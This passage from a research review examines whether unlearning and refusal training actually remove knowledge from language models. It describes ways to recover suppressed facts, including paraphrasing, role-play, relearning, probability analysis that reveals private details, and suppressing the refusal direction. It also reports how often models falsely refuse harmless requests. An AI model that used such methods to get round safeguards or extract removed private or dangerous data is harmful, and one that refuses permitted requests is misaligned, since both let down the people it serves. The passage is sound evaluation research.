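A further experiment suggests that how a model learned a fact affects unlearning, separately from how well the model knows it. Wu and colleagues trained models on passages that each combined many facts about one person. On unseen wording, Llama2-7B then gave the right answer a probability of 0.46, almost the same as after training on single sentences. But the relative area was only 0.49 to 0.57, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for single sentences, so unlearning degraded the facts meant to be kept almost as fast as the targeted ones. The area was 0.09 to 0.13 higher when each passage simply listed separate sentences.

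The identity of Reid Perry's father may therefore be hard to remove because the model learned it in the same passage as Richard's job and other children, rather than because it learned that fact especially well. These experiments cover only two unlearning methods and facts added by fine-tuning, so the results could differ for facts learned in pretraining.

### Counting the best of many attempts

Most knowledge tests ask each question in one wording and score one answer. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, ask each question in 15 paraphrases, both alone and after three questions from the retain set. They count a fact as forgotten only if the model never answers correctly:

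$$J_W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j c_{ij}$$

Here c_ij is 1 if the model answers version j of question i correctly and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of facts. Another language model also replaced ROUGE as the judge. On 400 answers, this judge agreed closely with people, while ROUGE did not. Changing the scoring method also changed the ranking of unlearning methods on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people.

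Singh and colleagues applied this to 100 questions about little-known historical facts, such as details of the Salem witch trials. Measured knowledge was higher than with a single wording by up to 29 percentage points in unlearned models and by 31 points, reaching 76%, in the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A single wording therefore understates what a model knows with or without unlearning, and part of the rise for unlearned models comes from the stricter test.

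Scoring a model on the best of many attempts also gives more credit for guessing. A model with an independent 2% chance of guessing right on each of 15 paraphrases has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. Singh and colleagues limited this problem by choosing questions that are hard to guess, but a test with easier questions would need a reference model tested on the same paraphrases.

Even by this standard, some methods left little measurable knowledge. RMU left 19%, NPO 6%, and gradient ascent with added retain training 2%. NPO also cut accuracy on retained questions from 52.6% to 16.0%. Plain gradient ascent reduced both the measurable knowledge and the accuracy on retained questions to zero.

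Singh and colleagues' own method, JensUn, also left 0% but kept accuracy on retained questions at 52.3%. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to forget-set questions and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. Both parts use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions P and Q:

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

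D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can grow without limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed log 2 for each token, so unlike gradient ascent, JensUn does not push the model to keep changing indefinitely. A reply of "No idea" still does not show whether the knowledge is gone, so Singh and colleagues also tested whether it returned with further training.

Another approach is to ask the same question many times, sampling each word in proportion to its probability. If unlearning reduces the right answer's probability to 5%, a test that takes only the most probable answer will show complete forgetting, but 50 sampled answers will include the right one at least once 92% of the time. The same effect appears in tests of wording, where Hakimi and colleagues' edited model recited more of the targeted passages when it had 21 attempts.

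Here too, a reference model might guess the answer. If it did so on 1% of attempts, it would have a 39% chance of answering correctly at least once in 50 attempts. Comparing how often each model answers correctly is therefore more informative than checking whether it ever does.

Even a large sample of answers may not reveal all the knowledge a model contains. *Inside-Out* (2025), which is not about unlearning, tested how well different scoring methods ranked right answers above wrong ones. In three models, a method based on internal computations consistently did better than any method based on outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%. But researchers may be able to extract information from a model's internal computations that the model can't use when it answers.

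### Approaching a fact from another direction

Paraphrases of a question usually still name its subject. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a benchmark called SUITE that also uses other routes to the same fact. One of its four topics is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger:

- A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart.
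- A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- An indirect question asks how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred.

Each topic has 25 facts, and each question has 15 versions. As in Singh and colleagues' test, one correct answer is enough to count a fact as retained. The table shows the share of Challenger facts that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct retained after two kinds of unlearning. In the narrow kind, the forget set contained only direct questions. In the broad kind, it also contained reverse questions, and the retain set included more material close to the topic. Neither kind included indirect questions. PDU treats unlearning as an optimisation problem with constraints, and JensUn++ is a later version of JensUn.

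| Method | Narrow: direct | Narrow: direct or indirect | Narrow: any question | Broad: direct | Broad: direct or indirect | Broad: any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 16% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 96% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| PDU | 12% | 24% | 92% | 12% | 20% | 36% |
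| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 8% | 68% | 100% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After narrow unlearning, NPO, PDU and RMU all looked fairly successful on direct questions, but the models could still answer at least one kind of question about nearly every fact. Much of this comes from the reverse questions, which can sometimes be answered without knowing the exact fact. Someone who knows that the Challenger broke up during launch can answer the example question without knowing that it took 73 seconds. A correct answer shows that the model still knows about the disaster, which was also an unlearning target, but not that it knows the exact time.

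The indirect questions are better evidence about specific facts, and RMU did much worse on them than any other method. Peleg and colleagues found that it reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to "challenger" in lower case. RMU depended heavily on a single name in this test, although one might expect it to depend less on wording than NPO does because it aims to disrupt the processing of a whole subject.

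Broad unlearning helped every method except RMU. Some of the improvement is unsurprising because the broad forget set included reverse questions. But NPO also improved on direct and indirect questions combined, from 28% to 12%, so its earlier failures came partly from the choice of training examples.

Peleg and colleagues also had models unlearn all four topics in turn. JensUn++ reduced the share of facts that Llama knew from 95% to 3%, while the other four methods left between 14% and 38%. Asking in French or Spanish, using role-play and trying other ways to get round the JensUn++ training did not raise the 3% figure. JensUn++ trains the model to give a well-formed refusal, even when its response already contains part of the right answer. The facts came from pretraining, so there was no reference model without them to compare responses with.

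### Losing knowledge that should stay

Unlearning can also remove too much. Before unlearning, Llama correctly answered 44% of SUITE's questions about the Challenger shuttle that did not concern the disaster, such as the year of its first flight. After narrow unlearning, it scored 0% with gradient difference, RMU and both versions of JensUn, 16% with NPO and 12% with PDU. Some models also failed on harmless questions that shared only a word with the topic. For example, the model unlearned with NPO answered "C" when asked which letter in "Challenger" is the first to repeat.

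Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for such losses systematically. Their "knowledge holes" are sensible questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. The forget set must also not help to answer them. To find these questions, the researchers took keywords from harmful texts and wrote innocent questions around them. For example, a text about mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. They tested RMU, NPO and two variants of gradient ascent.

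Ko and colleagues report that a judge gave the lowest possible score to answers to 75.2% of these keyword questions, usually because the answers were incomplete or gibberish. They also trained another model to write questions on wider topics that would make the unlearned model fail. The failure rate on these questions was as high as 98.7%, but it is a poor measure of how much knowledge was lost overall, because the question-writing model was rewarded for finding failures and they kept only the questions with the highest reward. The rate for keyword questions is more informative, since nobody chose those questions based on the unlearned model's answers.

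Standard benchmarks can miss this damage, and Ko and colleagues picked methods that had done well on them. On multiple-choice tests like MMLU, a model can choose the right option even if it can no longer write a coherent answer. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, unlearning with gradient difference lowered MMLU accuracy only from 59.6% to 57.5%. But when a judge compared the two models' answers to ordinary requests, the unlearned model's win rate against the original was 22%, where equal quality would give 50%.

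*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar losses in models that also accept images as input. It does not establish whether removing images of weapons would make a model worse at recognising tools.

A model that produces gibberish about bombs or cooking after unlearning may still have the knowledge and have lost only the ability to answer. Ko and colleagues tried teaching the lost harmless answers again and adding the affected questions to the retain set, but new gaps appeared in what the model could answer, and it became harder to keep the harmful content out.

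### Where the wording goes and the knowledge stays

The pattern is clearest in DUSK, which has a reference model for both measures. Task vectors are the best example, since they brought the wording score close to the reference (33.3 against 35.5) but still scored 35.3 on facts where the reference model scored very low. Plain NPO and RMU fit the pattern less well because they also left some of the wording. Most versions of gradient ascent left less of the wording than the reference model has and damaged a lot of shared knowledge, so their results look more like general harm with some facts surviving.

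NPO also fits the pattern when the forget set's questions cover each fact from only one direction, but much less when the set is broader. RMU's failure on SUITE is a different problem. Its effect depended on a name in the question, and a model can avoid a topic when a name appears without losing the wording of any particular text.

JensUn and JensUn++ are the main exceptions. After they were used to unlearn the historical facts, rephrased or indirect questions recovered almost nothing, and the models mostly kept their general abilities. By contrast, with plain gradient ascent and in the knowledge holes cases, the model also stops giving useful answers about things nobody asked it to forget.

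## How suppressed knowledge is retrieved or relearned

Researchers can test whether a model has lost knowledge or only lost access to it by asking it to recognise the answer, examining its output probabilities, letting it reason for longer or training it a little further.

### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

Even models that nobody has tried to unlearn cannot recall everything they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They check two things about each fact:

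- **Whether the model has encoded it.** The prompt contains the source text up to the point where the answer appears, and the model has to supply the answer. There are two versions of this task, and passing either is enough.
- **Whether the model knows it.** The model has to answer four questions without the source text. In the Oasis example, two would ask for the club and two for the band, in different wordings. The model has to pass all four.

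The model responds to each question eight times, and passes if more than half of the gradable responses are right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. When they could reason first, the failures fell to 11–12%. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded, so the models were probably not just working out the answers from other knowledge.

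Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the scoring, which requires a model to pass only one of two encoding tasks but all four knowledge questions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would meet the encoding standard for 99% of facts and the knowledge standard for only 66%, even though the tasks were equally hard. Results for the same fact are surely correlated, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but the size of the gap still depends on the scoring rule.

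Comparisons between similar questions avoid this difficulty. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the source text and 74% when it ran in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones for any of the 13 models, so the models could recognise answers they could not produce. Rewording a question without reversing it had no significant effect in any of 104 tests.

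### Recognising an answer without producing it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked the same difference during training. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, with ten paraphrased sentences for each fact. They repeatedly tested whether the models could produce the answer, accept it when it was proposed and reject a wrong one. None of the test questions appeared in the training data.

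All the models learned to verify answers before they could produce them. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score.

In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the answer to each fact and trained the models only on the new version. The models began to give the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one, but they still accepted the old answer as correct when asked about it. Some unlearning methods also train a model to give a different response, so a test that only checks which answer the model gives could miss the same kind of leftover knowledge.

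Well-known models show a similar gap for facts moderately covered on the web. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88%.

Verification is easier than recall, however, because random guessing is right half the time and partial knowledge can be enough. A model that remembers only that Richard Perry was born in the 1950s can reject 1985 without being able to produce 1956. In fuzzy-trace theory's terms, it could pass using gist. Successful verification therefore shows that a model has kept something about a fact, but not that it has kept the exact detail.

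### Savings

Relearning can reveal memories too weak for recall or recognition. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and measured how much less work he needed to learn them again, a reduction psychologists call "savings".

For an unlearned model, the natural comparison is with a reference model, which never learned the material:

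$$S = \frac{N_{\text{ref}} - N_{\text{unl}}}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here N_ref and N_unl are the numbers of training steps that the reference model and the unlearned model need to reach the same score. If the reference model needs 400 steps and the unlearned model needs 60, savings are (400 − 60)/400, or 0.85. The unlearned model needs 85% fewer steps, so much of the knowledge was probably still there. Savings of zero mean the unlearned model learns no faster than a model new to the material.

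The two models need the same training data, settings and target score. Even then, low or even negative savings can mislead, because a model that unlearning has badly damaged may learn everything slowly.

Savings can also be calculated only if the reference model can eventually learn the task. If the further training contains nothing about the target facts, the reference model will never reach the target score, so N_ref has no finite value. In that case, it is better to measure how much each model's score rises after a fixed amount of training. Most relearning experiments report scores this way, so their results cannot be converted into savings.

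### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If an unlearned model is trained on its forget set and then tested on the same material, its score may rise either because old knowledge has returned or because the training has taught the answers again. Deeb and Roger separate these effects in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) by dividing the unlearned facts into two groups, retraining the model on one group and testing it on the other.

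Retraining a model on some of the removed facts can show whether the others survived unlearning, but only if the facts are independent. Suppose a developer removes the names of many people's fathers, including Reid Perry's, then retrains the model on all the names except that one. The retraining data doesn't include Reid's father's name, so if the model correctly answers "Richard", the name must have survived the unlearning. Roger writes in the post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that the retraining should make the model "try" to answer, but trying does not help if the information is gone.

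Deeb and Roger retrain the unlearned and original models in the same way, then divide the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts by the original model's. This recovery rate was above 88% for three datasets of knowledge from pretraining. Because guessing gives 25% accuracy on a four-option test, a model that had recovered nothing would still have a recovery rate of 36% if the original model scored 70%. In that case, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, far above guessing.

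Most of the forgotten knowledge came back with retraining, even when the researchers strengthened the unlearning until accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%. The need to protect other abilities therefore does not explain why the methods failed to remove the knowledge.

In contrast, retraining recovered nothing from a fourth dataset, which consisted of random pairs of names and birthdays that the model had learned by fine-tuning. The unlearned facts had seemed recoverable in the first version of this dataset, but it accidentally gave some names two different birthdays, an error that Deeb and Roger later corrected. Unlearning may therefore work better on facts from recent fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining. If so, benchmarks built on invented people, such as TOFU and DUSK, could make methods look more effective than they would be on knowledge learned from the web.

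A method's purpose is also a poor guide to its effect. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classifies gradient ascent and NPO as methods meant to remove knowledge, and RMU as one meant to suppress it. It reviews growing evidence that methods meant to remove knowledge often only suppress it.

### Answers that a model has learned to avoid

Facts may remain in a model even if retraining fails to recover them. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found traces of unlearned details without training the model further. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained DeepSeek-7B until it could reproduce every detail. They then made it unlearn some details and examined the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

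After one version of gradient ascent, the model answered questions about the targeted postcodes with nonsense, and its forgetting was scored as perfect on the usual test. But the model had become less likely to produce the correct characters than the others, and this pattern alone revealed nearly 97% of the postcodes. The same analysis performed close to chance on a reference model trained without the postcodes. The postcode test covered only five people, but the same weakness appeared for the other three kinds of detail and in a second model.

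Training the model to reply "I don't know" left the details even easier to find. On a scale where 0 means every answer is right, the error for birth years fell from 0.82 in ordinary replies to 0.03 when the researchers considered only replies in the form of a year. For social insurance numbers, it fell from 0.53 to 0.33.

NPO resisted retrieval better, as one might expect, since its loss weakens once an answer becomes unlikely. But a wider search of the model's more probable answers still came closer to the forgotten postcodes than the same number of random guesses.

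A strongly avoided answer could also stay hidden in Deeb and Roger's test, since training a model on other people's birthdays would do little to make it favour a particular date it has learned to avoid. It is unknown whether this explains their result for birthdays, because the two studies used different facts and models. The analysis by Hu and colleagues requires full access to the model, so it is more useful to an auditor than to an ordinary user.

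### Reversible and irreversible collapse

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies the outcomes of unlearning in two ways. Forgetting is reversible if brief further training restores performance on the forget set, and catastrophic if the model also loses what it should have kept. The goal is irreversible forgetting that is not catastrophic.

One experiment used gradient ascent on Yi-6B, an open model, for 100 removal requests in a row, then trained the model once on all the material it was supposed to have forgotten, a mixture of research abstracts and computer code. The two runs below differ only in the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The higher rate was six times the lower one.

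| Stage | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 78.9% | 65.5% |
| Lower rate, after unlearning | 9.1% | 6.2% |
| Lower rate, after relearning | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Higher rate, after unlearning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Higher rate, after relearning | 2.1% | 1.8% |

Both models performed badly after unlearning, but only one failed to recover. In the run with the lower rate, relearning on only the forget set restored almost all of the performance on the retain set, so most of what the model had lost was evidently still in its weights. The 80.0% is harder to interpret because the model had just trained on the forget set, and there was no reference model for measuring how much such training teaches.

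The run with the higher rate meets the definition of irreversible forgetting, but it failed to remove knowledge selectively, because the model can no longer predict any text. Resistance to relearning is therefore evidence of removal only if the model can still learn other things at a normal speed.

Xu and colleagues could tell the two runs apart before relearning by measuring how far the model's activations had moved from their original pattern. On the forget set, the average distance was about 12 at the lower rate and 133 at the higher one. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) similarly found that the distance between an image classifier's weights before and after unlearning predicts resistance to relearning. Further training raised the unlearned models' accuracy on the forgotten images, while the control, a model retrained without those images, stayed at 50%.

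Xu and colleagues came closest to irreversible unlearning with WAGLE, a method that restricts unlearning to the most influential parameters. It lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data then raised it only to 31.5%. They call this case "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because accuracy on the retain set had also dropped by 14 points and training on unrelated data is a weak test of recovery. In their main experiments, training on as little as a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

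### Similar sentences restore more than the same topic

Forgotten material can also return after further training on harmless text that does not contain it, an effect called benign relearning. The usual explanation was that the harmless text restores the material because their topics are related, so training on text about Harry Potter's friends would bring back a forgotten passage from the books. Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, supported this explanation, since closely related text restored more than unrelated text did.

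Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the sentences matters more. They had Llama-2-7b forget ten of the fictional authors in TOFU, then tested it on questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. They compared two kinds of further training:

- **Same topic:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
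- **Same form:** questions asking for the full names of other authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

Similarity of form was measured by dividing the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracting the result from 1. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first kind and 0.45 for the second.

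The table shows how often the model gave the full name of a forgotten author.

| Steps of further training | Same topic | Same form | Reference model, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

This is unusually good evidence because neither kind of training taught the reference model any of the names, so the names that returned must have survived unlearning. Training on the same topic did not help, even though it contained the forgotten authors' names and sometimes their birthplaces. Ten authors is a small sample, but the pattern held for gradient ascent, NPO and a third method, and in a second model.

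Yoon and colleagues trace the effect to the stock phrases that answers in TOFU repeat, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning lowered the probability of these phrases more than that of the names. When the researchers supplied the opening of the answer, an unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. The model had mainly lost the ability to start the answer. Training on similar sentences restored that ability, and the model then produced the name again.

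In BLUR, the related texts were longer and so gave the model more training. In a re-examination that used equal numbers of steps and counted the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter test, even meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry.

This weakens the explanation based on topic but does not establish the one based on form. The average similarity of BLUR's texts to the forgotten material ranged only from about 0.18 to 0.23. On all three benchmarks, the texts closest in topic were also closest in form.

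In a further Harry Potter experiment, the model's answers about Harry Potter improved greatly after practice on questions about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday. A passage about Harry that contained half of the answers helped little. But another model scored how well each response answered the question, and the tested model had never been trained to hold a conversation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice in answering questions, and the experiment had no reference model to show how much.

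### What the result means for meaning cues

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that cues with the same meaning bring back gist. At first sight, the results from Yoon and colleagues suggest that a cue's wording matters more than its meaning. They count against the loose idea that any related text will help retrieve a model's suppressed knowledge.

However, these results do not test the theory's own claim. The proper meaning cue for a question about an author's name would be a paraphrase of that question. A question about the author's birthplace shares its subject but has a different meaning. Further training also changes the model's weights, whereas a cue only affects what the model retrieves. Finally, the material that returned was a full name, which psychologists would usually class as a verbatim detail.

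The evidence better fits a more modest reading, in which unlearning tied the suppression to a form of words, so further training on that form undid it. If unlearning had instead disrupted a whole subject, as RMU aims to do, training on text about that subject might restore the knowledge more effectively. A fuller experiment would compare further training on all four combinations of same or different topic and same or different form. Yoon and colleagues' main experiment covers two of them.

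Their remedy supports this reading. They rewrote each question in the forget set in a different style before unlearning, so that the model could not satisfy the training by suppressing one stock phrase. After 50 steps of this unlearning, training on the original form of question no longer brought the names back. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with an overlap between its answers and the right ones on the retain set of 0.41, compared with 0.10 after ordinary unlearning. These results agree with Wu and colleagues' finding that facts learned in several wordings are usually easier to remove selectively, and with the better results Peleg and colleagues obtained from broader forget sets.

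The test of the remedy was lenient, though, because rewriting the forget set also made it less similar to the text used for relearning (the similarity score fell from 0.45 to 0.22). By Yoon and colleagues' own account, the real threat would now be text that resembles the rewritten questions. Better evidence for the remedy is that, by the later stages of unlearning, supplying the opening of the answer no longer produced any of the names.

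### Facts that surface in reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a forgotten fact can appear there even if the final answer omits it. In *GUARD*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) score forgetting separately in the answer and in the reasoning, using a version of TOFU for reasoning models. The table gives results after unlearning 5% of the authors in the dataset, and a score of 1 means complete forgetting.

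| Method | 8B model, answer | 8B model, reasoning | 14B model, answer | 14B model, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference optimization | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| R²MU | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| GUARD | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Preference optimization trains the model to refuse in its final answer, but the reasoning before the refusal may still discuss the fact. GUARD is designed to prevent this. It uses another model to rewrite the chains of reasoning that disclose the fact so that they move naturally towards uncertainty and end in a refusal, then trains the target model to respond that way. GUARD still scores lower for reasoning than for answers in both models tested.

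In the larger model, the reasoning did not leak more than the answers after gradient ascent or R²MU, a version of RMU for reasoning models. The problem seems to be worst for methods built around refusals, although the starting scores differ too. Before unlearning, the 8B model scored 0.15 for answers and 0.01 for reasoning.

R²MU has the highest forgetting scores for the 8B model, but it badly damaged that model's output. On a separate scale from 0 to 1 for fluent, well-formed responses without invented facts, R²MU scored 0.02 and GUARD scored 0.85. GUARD's training explicitly targets how the model responds, so its scores are better evidence of suppression than of removal.

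When a model mentions a fact in its reasoning, it may have either recalled the fact or inferred it. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning often helps a model retrieve a fact it has stored. But a model may also infer a fact it has lost, as when it works out who Reid Perry's father is from the passage about Richard's children.

### Leaving the material out of training

If developers filter certain material out of the training data, the finished model has nothing to unlearn. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without text related to biological threats. The models did poorly on tests of that knowledge but kept their other abilities. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training, far more than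 models protected after training could withstand. Their savings were much closer to those of a reference model than to those of an unlearned one. They could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, as it might after a web search.

Filtering is likely to work less well against skills that a model can rebuild from other knowledge, such as hacking. Finding a weakness in a program depends on knowing how programs, networks and operating systems work, and a developer cannot filter out that knowledge without ruining the model's ability to write and repair software. By contrast, nobody can work out a stranger's postcode from general knowledge, and some specialised findings in virology are similarly hard to derive.

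If a model trained on data filtered to remove material on cyberattacks still did well on a hacking test, the filter might have missed some of the material, or the model might have rebuilt the skill from general programming knowledge. Questions about particular past attacks would help distinguish these explanations, because a model cannot deduce such details from general programming knowledge. If the model did poorly on those questions but well on practical tasks, that would suggest that the filter had worked and the model had rebuilt the skill.

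A skill rebuilt in this way would show a limit of using the reference model as a standard. For cyberattacks, the reference model is one trained without any text on them, however good it is at hacking. An unlearned model that matched it would fully meet the data-level standard but could still be good at hacking.

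## What refusal training changes and what it leaves in place

Refusal training teaches a model when to decline, and its usual objective contains nothing about the knowledge behind the declined answer. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write a common form of it as

$$L = \alpha \sum \ell(x_h, y_r) + (1-\alpha) \sum \ell(x_b, y_a)$$

Here x_h is a harmful request paired with a refusal y_r, x_b is a harmless request paired with a helpful answer y_a, ℓ is the model's loss on the response, and α sets the balance between the two kinds of pair. The formula does not include the dangerous answer. That answer becomes less likely only because probabilities have to add up to 1, so a model that nearly always begins with "I'm sorry" seldom begins with the answer.

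Preference methods are closer to unlearning because they train on pairs of responses and explicitly make the rejected one less likely. If the rejected response contains a dangerous answer, this part of the training resembles NPO and, like NPO, depends on wording.

### From the request to the first words

As a model processes a request, its activations represent the request's topic and whether it seems harmful. Just before the reply begins, features linked to refusal become active and change the probabilities of the first words. The rest of the reply tends to be consistent with those words.

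Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple way to control this process. They averaged a model's activations h on harmful and on harmless requests and took the difference, now known as the refusal direction:

$$r = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\, h(x) - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\, h(x)$$

Suppressing this direction reduced refusals. Adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless instructions, such as a request to list three health benefits of yoga. The weights had not changed, so the models had lost no knowledge of yoga. A model can therefore refuse a question even when it has the knowledge to answer it.

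Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase like "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Because this tests only wording, it can miss a refusal phrased differently or count a reply that apologises and then answers. They therefore used a second model to judge whether the reply was harmful.

Later work found more structure behind refusal than the single direction. *HARC* (2026) reports that in some layers, the signals for recognising harm separate from those for refusing, and it found this pattern in five model families. A model may therefore recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it.

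Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, unclear questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding almost any of them made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests. The refusals differed mainly in style. A direction from unclear questions produced short expressions of confusion, while one from safety refusals produced warnings about harm.

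Joad and colleagues explain this similarity with a shared core of features, active just before the answer starts, plus more specialised features that affect the style. Some of the similarity may be a ceiling effect, because most directions made the models refuse nearly everything at the strengths they report. Suppressing the safety direction left about 30–50% of refusals in place for unclear or impossible requests, which is better evidence for separate components.

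### "I can't" and "I don't know"

An unlearned model's reply may be "I don't know", while a refusal-trained model's may be "I can't help". Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these two kinds of reply using 213 sets of four matched prompts. A typical set might include a request for an invented person's phone number and a request for a real private individual's number. The other two were similar prompts that the model should answer.

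Son and colleagues found that the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. The component they shared made "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. The reasons for refusing became distinct only in the last layers, where safety refusals were associated with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model computes the decision to refuse before the reason for it.

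A classifier trained to detect safety refusals from activations also detected knowledge refusals with 81–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%.

This suggests that internal signals might help testers distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that withholds it. But the knowledge prompts mostly concerned things that do not exist, so a classifier could be detecting unfamiliar names. The study did not examine a model trained to say "I don't know" about facts it once knew, which is the case that matters for unlearning.

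### The training method matters too

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three base models to refuse. Supervised training used example replies, reasoning training added an explanation of the safety decision before each reply, and preference training used pairs of better and worse replies. The table shows how often each model gave unsafe replies to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

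| Training | Llama, unsafe | Llama, false refusals | Gemma, unsafe | Gemma, false refusals | Qwen, unsafe | Qwen, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 6.0% | 72.1% | 0.4% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Supervised | 34.3% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Preference | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Supervised and preference training produced refusal directions that resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning training. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal built up gradually through the layers after reasoning training, but peaked in the middle layers after the other methods.

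The comparison between supervised and reasoning training is cleaner than comparisons with preference training, which used a different number of prompts. Gemma's very low rate of false refusals after reasoning training may be too low, because a program counted false refusals by looking for stock phrases and could have missed those with unusual wording.

### Does refusal follow wording or meaning?

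A model that refuses because of wording should react to alarming words even in harmless requests. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested this with harmless prompts that models refused. Replacing one ordinary word with a less alarming synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

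In another of their experiments, however, adding a strongly alarming but irrelevant word to harmless prompts raised one model's refusal rate by 37 points more than adding neutral words did. In 98.6% of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. It had apparently understood a different request from the one intended, so a change of wording can affect refusal by changing how the model interprets the prompt.

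Xue and colleagues took harmful requests used in refusal training and had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent while keeping everything else. They call the harmless text that remains "refusal triggers". For example, a request about stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three increasing distances from the original. The closest version still mentioned the filing cabinet and legal access, while the most distant asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

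The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 with its original refusals removed declined these harmless requests, before and after new refusal training.

| Harmless request | Before training | After training, 20% weight on refusals | After training on refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original remnant | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Looser version | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
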